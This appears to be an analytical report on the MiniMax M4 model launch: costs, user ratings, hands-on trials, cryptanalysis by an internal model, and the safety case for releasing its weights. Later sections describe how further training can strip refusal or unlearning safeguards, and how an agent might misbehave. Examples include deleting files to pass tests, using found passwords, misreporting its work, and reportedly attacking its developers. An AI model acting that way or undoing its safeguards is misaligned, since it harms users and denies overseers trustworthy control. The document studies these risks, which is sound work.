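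| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | 1 hour 29 minutes | $1.97 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 51 minutes | $12.28 |

M4 saved $10.31 and took 38 minutes longer. If someone has to wait for the result, M4 is the better deal only if that person's time is worth less than about $16 an hour. If the agent works overnight, the delay doesn't matter. One game is too little evidence for a general price ratio, and the comparison includes no quality scores for the two games.

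### What voters on Arena prefer

M4 was the highest-ranked open model on Arena for both code and agents, 橘AI wrote on 6 December. Arena is a website on which people compare the work of different models. In its basic format, a visitor enters a request, sees the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns many such votes into ratings *R*, which work like those of chess players:

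probability that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ) / 400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, voters should prefer A 64% of the time.

New ratings are imprecise. After 400 votes between two equally good models, the margin of error is about 35 rating points in either direction. A model ranked first three days after release may therefore lose that place as more people vote, especially if its lead is small.

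These votes measure whether people like the results of requests they chose themselves, which most benchmarks don't measure. That suits web pages and games, which have no single correct answer, but it works less well for the payroll program. A voter will notice an ugly form or a broken button, but probably not that the program underpays night-shift workers by 2% on public holidays. Few voters will check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

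Style can also win votes without making a page more useful, as an animated sunrise might, and 橘AI found M4's web designs rather flashy. Appearance matters much less on FrontierCode, because a maintainer cares about how a change fits into the existing code and may never look at the finished page. M4 also leads the other Chinese models in the table on FrontierCode, so its coding ability goes beyond attractive designs.

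### Does M4 lead the Chinese and open models?

The independent results support MiniMax's description if a model tied for first place counts as "frontier". M4 ties with Kimi K3.1 Pro for first among Chinese models, costs less than half as much per task and scores higher on FrontierCode. Kimi is probably the better choice for an agent that works mainly on the command line.

Independent evidence is stronger for some of the seven domains than for others. Artificial Analysis's tests cover coding, expert knowledge and office work well, and Arena's votes cover part of design. None of the nine tests in the index focuses on chip design or operating a computer through its screen. For those two domains and self-improvement, MiniMax's claim that M4 leads still rests on the company's own table.

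MiniMax has not yet published M4's weights, so describing it as "open-source" is premature. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines, for example, can't use it yet. Among models whose weights are available, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score.

M4 may keep its position for at least a few weeks. 橘AI had heard that several competitors had postponed their releases until January, and thought M4 could end the year as the best open model. The reported delays are hearsay, and the prediction also assumes that MiniMax publishes the weights by the end of the year.

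### The gap to the best closed models

The best American models are still clearly ahead in programming. *MiniMax M4 출시* gives two comparisons from the technical report:

| Test | M4 | Closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33.0 | 48.8 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 15.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 44.0 | 73.3 | 29.3 |

M4 leads the Chinese models on FrontierCode, but its gap to the top model, Fable 5.2, is twice its lead over Kimi.

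The wider gap on SWE-Marathon could come from a fairly small difference in reliability if its tasks are as long as the name suggests. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, each task has ten stages, and a mistake at any stage ruins the result, then a model that completes each stage correctly 96.9% of the time will finish 73% of the tasks, and one that does so 92.1% of the time will finish 44%. M4 would then fail about two and a half times as often at each stage as the higher-scoring model. Noticing and repairing more of its mistakes could close much of the gap.

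mochongyu considered M4 the best Chinese model for knowledge work but somewhat weaker than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Neon. This judgment is consistent with the index, where 11 closed models rank above M4, but it is based on a few office tasks that the reporters tried with early access to the model.

MiniMax also accepts that it is behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to IT之家, Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, told users on 5 December that M4.1 would narrow the gap, but he would not promise that it would overtake Opus 5.5.

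## Trials by reporters and developers, and MiniMax's demonstrations

MiniMax's longest demonstration of M4 lasted 24 hours. The company gave the model an empty folder and told it to write a desktop browser without using Chromium, WebKit or any other existing engine (the part of a browser that turns a page's code into text and pictures). *MiniMax M4 最全实测* (辛峰, 2026) reports that M4 made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote 120,000 lines of Rust code.

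### What M4 built in 24 hours

凤凰网科技 explains that, to build the browser, M4 had to write code that reads HTML and CSS (a page's content and layout), draws two kinds of graphics, and runs JavaScript (the language of interactive pages). M4 looked for mistakes by opening pages in the unfinished browser and examining the resulting images.

At about ten tokens per line, the finished code comes to 1.2 million tokens, more than M4's context window, so the model could never process the whole program at once. It had to reopen files as needed, and the agent software must have dropped or summarised the older history.

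The run was probably cheap. At 146 tokens per second, M4 could write at most 12.6 million tokens in 24 hours, which would cost $39 at the foreign price. If each of the 4,000 calls re-sent 200,000 cached tokens, that would add $40.

The browser scored 100 out of 100 on Acid3, a 2008 test of many web page features and how they work together. That is a substantial result for one day's work. The developer of another new engine, described on Intellios' *cwbrowser* page, reports the same score after working alone for two years and using Google's JavaScript engine. But Acid3 is old and its checks are public, so an agent can pass them one by one without producing a browser that works on today's websites.

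Browser developers now use the Web Platform Tests, which are much larger than Acid3. In October, Ladybird (2026), a browser project with its own engine, reported that it had overtaken a preview version of Apple's Safari on these tests. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird's first alpha release*, then tried Ladybird on real websites. Most worked, including a page that compresses video, but one data tool did not. A similar trial of M4's browser would reveal more about it than Acid3 does.

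The only human help on record is the assignment. Without a full log, readers cannot tell whether anyone restarted the agent or gave it hints, or how many earlier runs failed. The source code of several browser engines is public and was probably in M4's training data, which would also have helped.

MiniMax's other showcase uses also produce visual results from code. IT之家's *MiniMax 旗舰模型 M4 首发上线 MiniMax Code* (2026) lists animated films, 3D games, 3D models that users can edit and take apart, and interactive web pages made from design drafts.

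### A stadium with 50,000 seats

The most demanding press trial came from mochongyu, who had early access and asked M4 to build part of a ticket website that lets customers see the view from any stadium seat before they buy.

Two copies of M4 worked on it. One wrote the code at very high reasoning effort, while the other, at medium effort, compared the work with the instructions and looked for bugs. They spent about 15 minutes installing software and planning, and finished after an hour and a half.

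The result had three tiers with almost 50,000 seats, a crowd that stood up and cheered, and 22 moving players. Pointing at a seat brought up its price and a rating of its view, and clicking the seat moved the camera there. M4 wrote more than 7,000 lines of code. It found that the rows in front blocked the camera and fixed this without help.

Another Chinese model of about the same size took three and a half hours with the same instructions. The comparison covers only time, not the quality of the results. The stadium was also invented, and a real ticket seller would need the actual seating plan and would have to check that the views were right.

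M4 wrote the stadium at about 78 lines per minute and the browser at about 83. The browser is therefore impressive mainly because M4 kept up this pace for 16 times as long and the parts still worked together.

### Editing photographs by sight

mochongyu also had M4 edit a batch of photographs in Adobe's Lightroom Classic. Most programs tell the operating system the names and positions of their buttons, and an agent can read this list. Lightroom Classic provides almost none of it, so M4 had to decide where to click from screenshots alone.

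After a few clumsy rounds of applying a preset to one photo at a time, M4 returned to the photo library and used a panel that applies a preset to many photos at once. The job took 16 minutes from the first instruction to export. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had taken 40 minutes for the same number of photos because it edited them one by one.

M4 saved time by finding a better method, so its advantage should grow with the number of photos. But the reporter chose not to correct DeepSeek's approach. A single hint to edit the photos as a batch might have removed most of the difference.

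M4 did usefully detect during the trial that its first approach was too slow, and changed it. The reporter now plans to have M4 import photos and apply presets during dinner, and to spend the time saved on finer edits.

### Office work and applications

mochongyu's office tests included a seven-slide review for a company's board and a report of more than 4,000 Chinese characters on the market for folding phones. The slides had accurate charts and needed only small changes. The report distinguished between phones shipped to shops and phones that customers had activated, and covered less obvious costs such as screen repairs after the warranty ends.

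智东西, another outlet with early access, tried five creative and technical tasks:

- a 3D virtual office, which M4 completed in one attempt
- a film, made entirely with code, that zooms from the human body down to atoms
- a travel website about the island of Hainan
- a dashboard of Warren Buffett's investments, for which M4 had to find the data online
- a shared whiteboard on which several people can edit and comment

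The reviewer liked all of them, but mostly judged their appearance, their organisation and whether the controls worked. The dashboard is useful to an investor only if its numbers are right, and confirming that requires checking them against Berkshire Hathaway's reports. The hard part of a shared whiteboard is handling two people moving the same note at once, or one of them losing the connection.

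### Comparisons with other models

Several testers compared M4 with a competitor by giving both the same task. The table includes the volleyball game from the previous section and a task 辛峰 describes, by a developer who posts as pr0mptcat.

| Task | M4 | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Volleyball game | 89 minutes, $1.97 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 51 minutes, $12.28 |
| pr0mptcat's task | 43 minutes, $2.04 | Claude Opus 5.5: 22 minutes, $8.56 |
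| Stadium | 90 minutes | Unnamed Chinese model: 210 minutes |
| Lightroom | 16 minutes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 40 minutes |

M4 was slower than both American models and faster than both Chinese ones. It was also much cheaper than the American models, though in pr0mptcat's test the difference was smaller than its prices suggest. M4's output price is about an eighth of Opus 5.5's, but the task cost almost a quarter as much with M4 as with Opus 5.5. If the other prices differ by a similar factor, M4 used about twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5. That would fit Artificial Analysis's finding that M4 writes twice as much as the median model in its price class.

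SandBase, which sells access to M4 and so benefits from good results, ran the largest trial. Within 24 hours of the launch, it ran more than 3,100 tasks in over 1,000 sandboxes. M4 took in 1.65 billion tokens, an average of about 530,000 per task, which is a tenth of the input in the 50-step payroll session. 辛峰 puts M4 in the same class as Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for long contexts, but tasks of this size are weak evidence of how it handles a million tokens.

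SandBase also gave the three models the same ten interactive 3D tasks. Two judges compared the results without knowing which model had made them, and judged each pair again with the positions swapped. M4 beat Opus 5.5 by 24 votes to 9 and Argon by 18 to 13. M4 cost an average of 29 cents per task, about an eleventh of what Opus 5.5 cost.

Blind judging and swapped positions make this better evidence than most launch-week trials. But the votes are not independent, because up to four concern the same pair of works. If all votes on a task always agreed, 24 to 9 would amount to winning about six of eight tasks. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that favourable to M4 about 14% of the time. The evidence for M4's lead over Argon is even weaker.

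### Weaknesses that testers found

M4 was worst at depicting people. mochongyu praised its buildings, lighting and moving objects, but found the faces in its 3D scenes crude. A likely reason is that the model builds these scenes from code alone. A few formulas can describe a stadium with thousands of identical seats, but the irregular curves of a face are harder to describe, and viewers notice small errors in them.

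橘AI found M4's visual taste much better than DeepSeek Flash's and better than GPT-6.2 Sol's, but clearly worse than Gemini 4 Neon's and Claude Fable's. One comparison used a real commission, a website for a technology podcast. Neon designed a spinning vinyl record that matched the podcast's logo, and the podcast adopted it. M4's version was similar in style but busier, with an animated sunrise that had less to do with the subject.

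In 橘AI's skiing game, M4 did better than GPT-6.2 Sol but worse than Opus 5.5. In another trial, pr0mptcat considered M4's result better than Opus 5.5's. In a test that 智东西 reports, M4 animated a gingerbread man from dough to baked biscuit, while Opus 5.6 produced only lumps of dough. Each comparison used only one task, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

M4 was also slow. 橘AI's web page took ten minutes, and some of mochongyu's complex scenes took 40 to 50 minutes. At the 120 tokens per second mochongyu observed, M4 could generate 72,000 tokens in ten minutes, while a 1,000-line page needs only about 10,000. M4 was therefore probably reasoning, checking and revising for most of the wait.

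### How far a few successes go

One success proves that M4 can do a task, but is little evidence of how often it will. Even SandBase's ten finished 3D tasks don't rule out a substantial failure rate, since a model that finishes only 74% of such tasks would complete all ten about 5% of the time. According to 辛峰, a developer who ran about 20 tests and a large coding task found that M4 did not lie or hide what it couldn't do. But a model that misreports its work in one run out of ten has a 12% chance of reporting accurately in all 20 runs.

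The published cases are also skewed in M4's favour. MiniMax decided who got early access, and developers are more likely to post a striking 3D world than a failed one. Many developers also chose tasks that look good in a short video. mochongyu reduced one source of bias by writing new instructions instead of copying them from well-known demonstrations, and by running M4 in other companies' coding tools as well as MiniMax Code.

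Trials of this kind may also be too easy to separate strong models. Two months before M4, 爱范儿's *和Opus 5.5同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1让Flash开始超纲了* (2026) reported a draw between M3.1 Flash and Opus 5.5 in a test of animated design. 字母榜's *MiniMax M3.1实测* (2026) reported a similar result for most design tasks. A draw with Opus 5.5 would therefore not distinguish M4 from M3.1 Flash, but a reviewer who used more than 30 3D tests of their own, also cited by 辛峰, found M4 far better, so larger sets of harder tasks evidently reveal differences that these trials miss.

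### Where the trials and benchmarks disagree

In both the trials and the benchmarks, M4 is cheap, slow and good at operating a computer. Its success in Lightroom is consistent with its OSWorld score, which is less than two points below Opus 5.5's, according to 网易科技's *MiniMax M4亮出狠活！用华为芯片跑出三倍效率，24小时从零造出浏览器* (2026).

Results in design are less consistent. On Design Arena, where people vote on designs, M4 is rated 5 points below Opus 5.5 for web pages. SandBase's 24 votes to 9 would correspond to a lead of about 170 points if the ratings work as they do on Arena. M4 may be especially strong in 3D, or SandBase's ten tasks may have suited it.

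The sharpest disagreement is about programming. mochongyu put M4 level with Opus 5.5 in building web interfaces, but M4 scores far lower than Opus 5.5 on long software projects (44.0 versus 72.5 on SWE-Marathon). The browser is consistent with this gap, since even a model that fails more than half of such projects will probably complete one within a few attempts.

Starting from an empty folder is also easier in one respect than working on existing software, because the model can choose a structure that suits it and there is no existing code to break. The reporter mochongyu tested the harder case once, after M4 had built a copy of the macOS desktop, by asking it to add a working web browser and repair the music player, which went silent when the user moved the playback slider. M4 traced the fault to the way the audio parts reconnected and fixed it without breaking other functions. On FrontierCode,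 which tests this kind of work on real projects, M4 is still about 14 points behind Opus 5.5.

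## Safety evaluation, reduced cyber abilities and the unreleased weights

MiniMax deliberately weakened the cyber abilities of the M4 version available through the API. SecurityLab's *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (2026) reports that the company restricted some of the model's abilities because it proved so capable at cyberattacks in pre-launch tests. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that a full "cyber edition" will go only to vetted research institutions.

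### The conditions for publishing the weights

Before MiniMax publishes M4's weights, it wants to evaluate the model's safety itself and have outsiders do the same, which it hopes will take only weeks. It has not named the outside evaluators, described their tests or set a public threshold for stopping the release. Without one, if an evaluator found that M4 could break into 30% of a set of practice networks, MiniMax could decide afterwards whether that was acceptable, and outsiders could not tell whether any result would have changed the plan.

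If evaluators receive only the weakened version, they will learn how it behaves for ordinary users, but not how much of the missing ability a determined user could restore.

On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) described the weights release as delayed. That does not necessarily mean the schedule has slipped, because MiniMax had made the release depend on the evaluations from the start and had never given a date.

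A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights is also normal. MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March without weights, and ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) interpreted this as a possible turn away from open models. The company released the weights on 12 April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to release its weights within 11 days of announcing the model.

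| Model | Announced | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 18 March | 12 April | 25 days |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Planned by 4 November | Up to 11 days |
| M4 | 3 December | After safety evaluations | "Within weeks" |

If MiniMax took as long to release M4's weights as it took to release M2.7's, they would appear on 28 December. A much longer wait would suggest that the evaluations had revealed a problem or that MiniMax had changed its mind about releasing the weights.

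### What MiniMax's internal model broke

Two weeks before M4's launch, MiniMax published *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, which describes how an unreleased model, called MIM, found weaknesses in ciphers and related designs. Many of MIM's targets came from CryptanalysisBench, a test created by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions. The test draws on four competitions in which the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit designs. MIM worked on the harder part, which includes 135 publicly reviewed designs with no known practical attack.

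Two of the designs it broke were hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software uses fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file, so it should be infeasible to find a collision, two different inputs with the same fingerprint. For a fingerprint of *n* bits, blind search takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts:

2^(256/2) = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 10²² years. MIM's attack on Waterfall-256, a design submitted for the SHA-3 standard, found collisions in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. Its attack on Blender-256, another SHA-3 candidate, took between 0.36 and 2.3 seconds.

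MIM also broke two candidate encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Breaking one of them, LOCKER, requires solving a very large system of equations. MIM reduced the table needed for this from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, then recovered the shared secret in two seconds.

In other cases only the implementation was faulty. The official code for the signature scheme DRS combined its checks with the operator & where its programmers had meant &&. The operator && tests whether both numbers are nonzero, while & compares them bit by bit, so 1 && 2 is true but 1 & 2 is zero. Earlier reviewers had missed the mistake, which allowed MIM to forge signatures using only the public key. MiniMax reports more than a dozen previously unreported bugs of this general kind.

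The largest set of results concerns McEliece, an encryption method from 1978 that remains a candidate for protecting data against attacks by quantum computers. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, publishes McEliece puzzles for researchers to solve. MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them for puzzles that had no published solution, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026).

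MiniMax reported that its solver was up to 43,400 times as fast as existing ones. 21世纪经济报道's *MiniMax攻破密码难题* (2026) noted that some people had restated this as "forty thousand times faster than Claude". The speedup is between the programs that solve the puzzles, not the models that helped write them. The newspaper also reports that MIM's program needed 1.80 to 5.36 seconds for a task that had taken 9.20 hours on Anthropic's cluster. That is 6,180 to 18,400 times as fast, so the 43,400 figure must come from another comparison.

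Even a speedup of 43,400 would not break a full-strength cipher. It equals about 2^15.4, so an attack that needed 2^128 steps would still need about 2^112.6. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would take 250 million years. (This assumes that the speedup stays the same at larger sizes. If it grows, the design loses more of its margin.)

None of the results is an attack on AES, RSA or SHA-256, which protect much of today's communication. Unnamed experts quoted by 21世纪经济报道 agreed that the published work showed no practical break of mainstream ciphers. They also wanted leading AI companies to disclose whether they had tried their strongest models on deployed systems, and with what result. The request is reasonable, because a company that found a serious weakness in a deployed cipher would have good reason to delay publishing it.

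The published attacks are stronger evidence than companies usually give for their own claims, because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers the secret. But readers cannot tell from the code how many attempts failed or how much the researchers helped. According to TechNode, MiniMax credits most of the findings to the model, while its team organised and verified them.

The programming bugs may matter more for M4's safety than the broken ciphers. Hardly anyone relies on a design that NIST rejected years ago, but banks and hospitals run millions of lines of code that reviewers have read less carefully than NIST competition entries. A model that can find a wrong operator in a competition entry can probably find one in that code too.

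### Is MIM a version of M4?

MiniMax describes MIM as an "internal-only research model" and has not explained how it was trained. CoinLab treats it as separate from M4. MIM has no public weights or API, though qualified researchers can ask for access by email.

An AIAIAI.FYI article summarises a South China Morning Post interview in which MiniMax's head of AI safety credited "an M4 model" with breaking several algorithms submitted to NIST. The description matches MIM's results, and MIM was the company's latest internal model 13 days before M4 came out. MIM is therefore probably a member of the M4 family without the public version's restrictions, perhaps with extra training in mathematics and cryptography. This does not mean that customers can repeat the attacks with the M4 available through the API.

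MIM's results are much more relevant to the risk from M4's published weights if both models came from the same base model. In that case, the weights may contain much of what made the attacks possible, and users could try to recover it with further training.

### From a pledge of openness to talk of closed models

In July 2026 MiniMax pledged to keep releasing the weights of its frontier models. In the December interview, the company's head of AI safety argued that concerns about encryption may make restricted, closed-source AI necessary. MiniMax could honour both positions by publishing the weakened M4 and keeping models such as MIM private. But the pledge would then cover only models the company considers safe to publish, and these may fall further and further behind its most capable ones.

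Other Chinese companies face the same choice. According to a TechNode headline from the day after M4's launch, DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. Tencent removed the hacking ability of its model Hy4 but kept the model's defensive skills, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written, editor-reviewed summary of press reports. The summary links these restrictions to several hacking incidents.

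Researchers had expected such a change. Shen (2026) reported in July that China was weighing the security risks of open weights against their value to its technology strategy. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, thought China might decide that the strongest models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Anthropic had already restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected American organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws.

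### Why a release cannot be undone

As long as M4 runs only on MiniMax's servers, the company can block a dangerous request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone who has a copy can make another. At 4 bits per parameter, M4 fits on a single large solid-state drive.

Withholding the weights by mistake is easier to correct than publishing them by mistake. If MiniMax later finds that M4 is safe, it can still publish them, and users will have lost some months. But if a tester finds a dangerous ability after publication, deleting the files from the public repository won't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Testers also get better at drawing out a model's abilities over time, so an evaluation in December may miss what users discover in June.

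Whether the restrictions survive a release depends on how MiniMax imposed them, which it has not disclosed. These are the common methods:

| Method | What it does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the server | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | Users simply run the model without it |
| Training to refuse | Makes the model decline, but leaves the ability in place | Further training can often reverse it quickly |
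| Unlearning | Tries to remove the ability from a trained model | Further training often restores it |
| Leaving out training data | Keeps the model from learning the material | Users have to teach it from the start |

The evidence on unlearning is discouraging. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods and were able to undo them within 16 steps of further training. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and ordinary training takes many thousands.

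Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods allowed. They did no worse in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

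This last finding is a bigger problem for cyber abilities than for biology. An agent that can search the web can read about a known flaw, and exploiting it takes the same programming skill that customers pay for. A model trained without any text about hacking would still program very well. Tencent nevertheless seems to have tried a form of this approach, since one of the Reuters headlines that Techkoll lists describes a model trained with limited cybersecurity data. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are already public, so outsiders can test how well such restrictions hold in a model of M4's size.

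The arithmetic would not deter many attackers. Training M4 takes about 396 billion operations per token, so 300 million tokens would take:

300 million × 396 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute in the earlier example with 30 trillion tokens. A single Huawei 950DT running at 40% of its 8-bit peak could do it in 83 hours. MiniMax paid about $2 per chip-hour to rent the Nvidia chips for M1, so at a similar price the run would cost a few hundred dollars, or a few thousand if it used the chips inefficiently. Memory is the harder part, because holding the weights at 8 bits takes 20 of Huawei's chips, and training needs more. A criminal group or a government could rent that many, but a teenager couldn't do the training on a gaming computer.

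Restoring skill at long attacks might cost more, because the model would have to practise on simulated networks with RL instead of reading text. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable further training could make it in biology and hacking, using hacking puzzles for the latter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the trained model still did worse than the company's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

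MiniMax could test how much protection M4's restrictions offer by comparing the weakened model, the Cyber edition and a copy of the weakened model that testers had retrained. If retraining restored most of the missing cyber ability, the restrictions would still be useful on MiniMax's servers but would offer little protection once the weights were released.

### The case for releasing them

With public weights, outsiders could examine M4 without MiniMax's permission and publish results that the company dislikes. They could check its size, test its recall over a million tokens, and look inside the model for behaviour that does not appear in its answers. An evaluator that MiniMax chooses may have to give up some of this freedom in return for access.

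A downloaded copy of the weights also stays the same. A company can change the model behind an API at any time, so a researcher who repeats a test later may be testing a different model. With a fixed copy, another laboratory can repeat the experiment exactly, and a hospital can be sure it is still running the model it approved.

If MiniMax released the weights, organisations that must keep their data on their own machines could use M4, and others could adapt it, as HUMAIN did with M3. Competing companies could also offer the model, which would limit what MiniMax could charge, and customers could keep using it if MiniMax withdrew it or went out of business.

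Defenders would gain as well, because the search for a flaw is the same whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. If the developers of the payroll program asked M4 to look for ways a user could read other people's salaries, they would want the model to have its full cyber abilities. The Cyber edition serves approved security institutions, but much software depends on volunteers and small companies that may never get approval.

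Castro (2026) makes a related argument about cryptography in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. Castro warns that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, in response to reports that the US National Security Agency was considering restrictions on AI-powered research. The argument supports publishing findings more directly than publishing models. MiniMax separated the two with MIM, releasing papers and attack code but no weights.

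The benefit of withholding M4's weights also depends on what attackers already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches M4 overall and is better at command-line tasks, which are closer to hacking than most of the other tests. If a retrained Kimi can carry out the same attacks, releasing M4's weights would add little danger. MiniMax could test this by retraining both models the same way and running them on the same practice networks.

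If each model is compared only with the last release, as M4 is with Kimi, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody evaluated as a whole. Measuring M4's abilities against a fixed threshold would prevent this.

The best case for release would combine that threshold with evidence from retrained models. Without either, the public benefits are fairly certain and the size of the risk is unknown. Waiting a few weeks for those tests does little harm, since MiniMax can still publish the weights afterwards and could not take them back once released. Waiting indefinitely would do much more harm, especially if the company never explained what was missing.

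### Export rules and the licence

China's government may also have a say. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft treats the ways of offering a model abroad differently:

- It does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, so foreign customers could keep using M4 on MiniMax's servers.
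- It does cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, which could affect a foreign institution that wanted its own copy of the Cyber edition.
- It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports.

M4's weights are not yet public, so the exemption for public technology does not cover their first release. If the final list covers a model like M4, MiniMax would probably need the simplified licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

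The Chinese government does not seem to want to stop AI companies from doing business. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which said companies could continue commercialisation "as usual". This is reassuring for M4's API, but the statement dates from October, before M4 existed as a product, and the account has no authority to grant export licences.

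MiniMax will also have to choose its own licence for M4, most likely one based on M3's, which restricts business use. Such terms protect MiniMax's income because large companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, are likely to follow them. They would not stop a criminal from retraining M4 for attacks, so they cannot replace a safety evaluation.

### How M4 behaves as an agent

An agent can also cause harm without a malicious user. It might delete files to make a failing test pass, use a password it found, or report work it never did. Tests of skill usually miss such behaviour. LabIndex lists a score of 74.2 for M3 on MCP-Atlas, a test of software tool use. That score reflects how well the model used the tools, not whether it also did something its user would have forbidden.

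MiniMax has published no results for M4 from tests designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving. SecurityLab claims in a headline that M4 attacked its own developers. Judging that claim requires knowing M4's task, what access it had, and whether the attack was part of a security test. The behavior would be expected if M4 had been told to attack a practice network, but dangerous if it attacked its developers' machines to finish an unrelated task.

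The other evidence is that one developer had about 20 honest runs and that MiniMax has tried to remove RL tasks that reward cheating. This is only mildly encouraging, because rare misbehaviour can matter a great deal in long sessions. If one tool call in 10,000 did something harmful, a session as long as the one that produced M4's browser would have a 33% chance of including at least one harmful call.

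Detecting problems that rare takes many trials. If testers see no misconduct in *n* independent sessions, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is 15% for 20 sessions and 0.1% for 3,000. SandBase's trial was already that large, but someone would still have to read the logs for misconduct and include tasks in which cheating is easier than doing the work.
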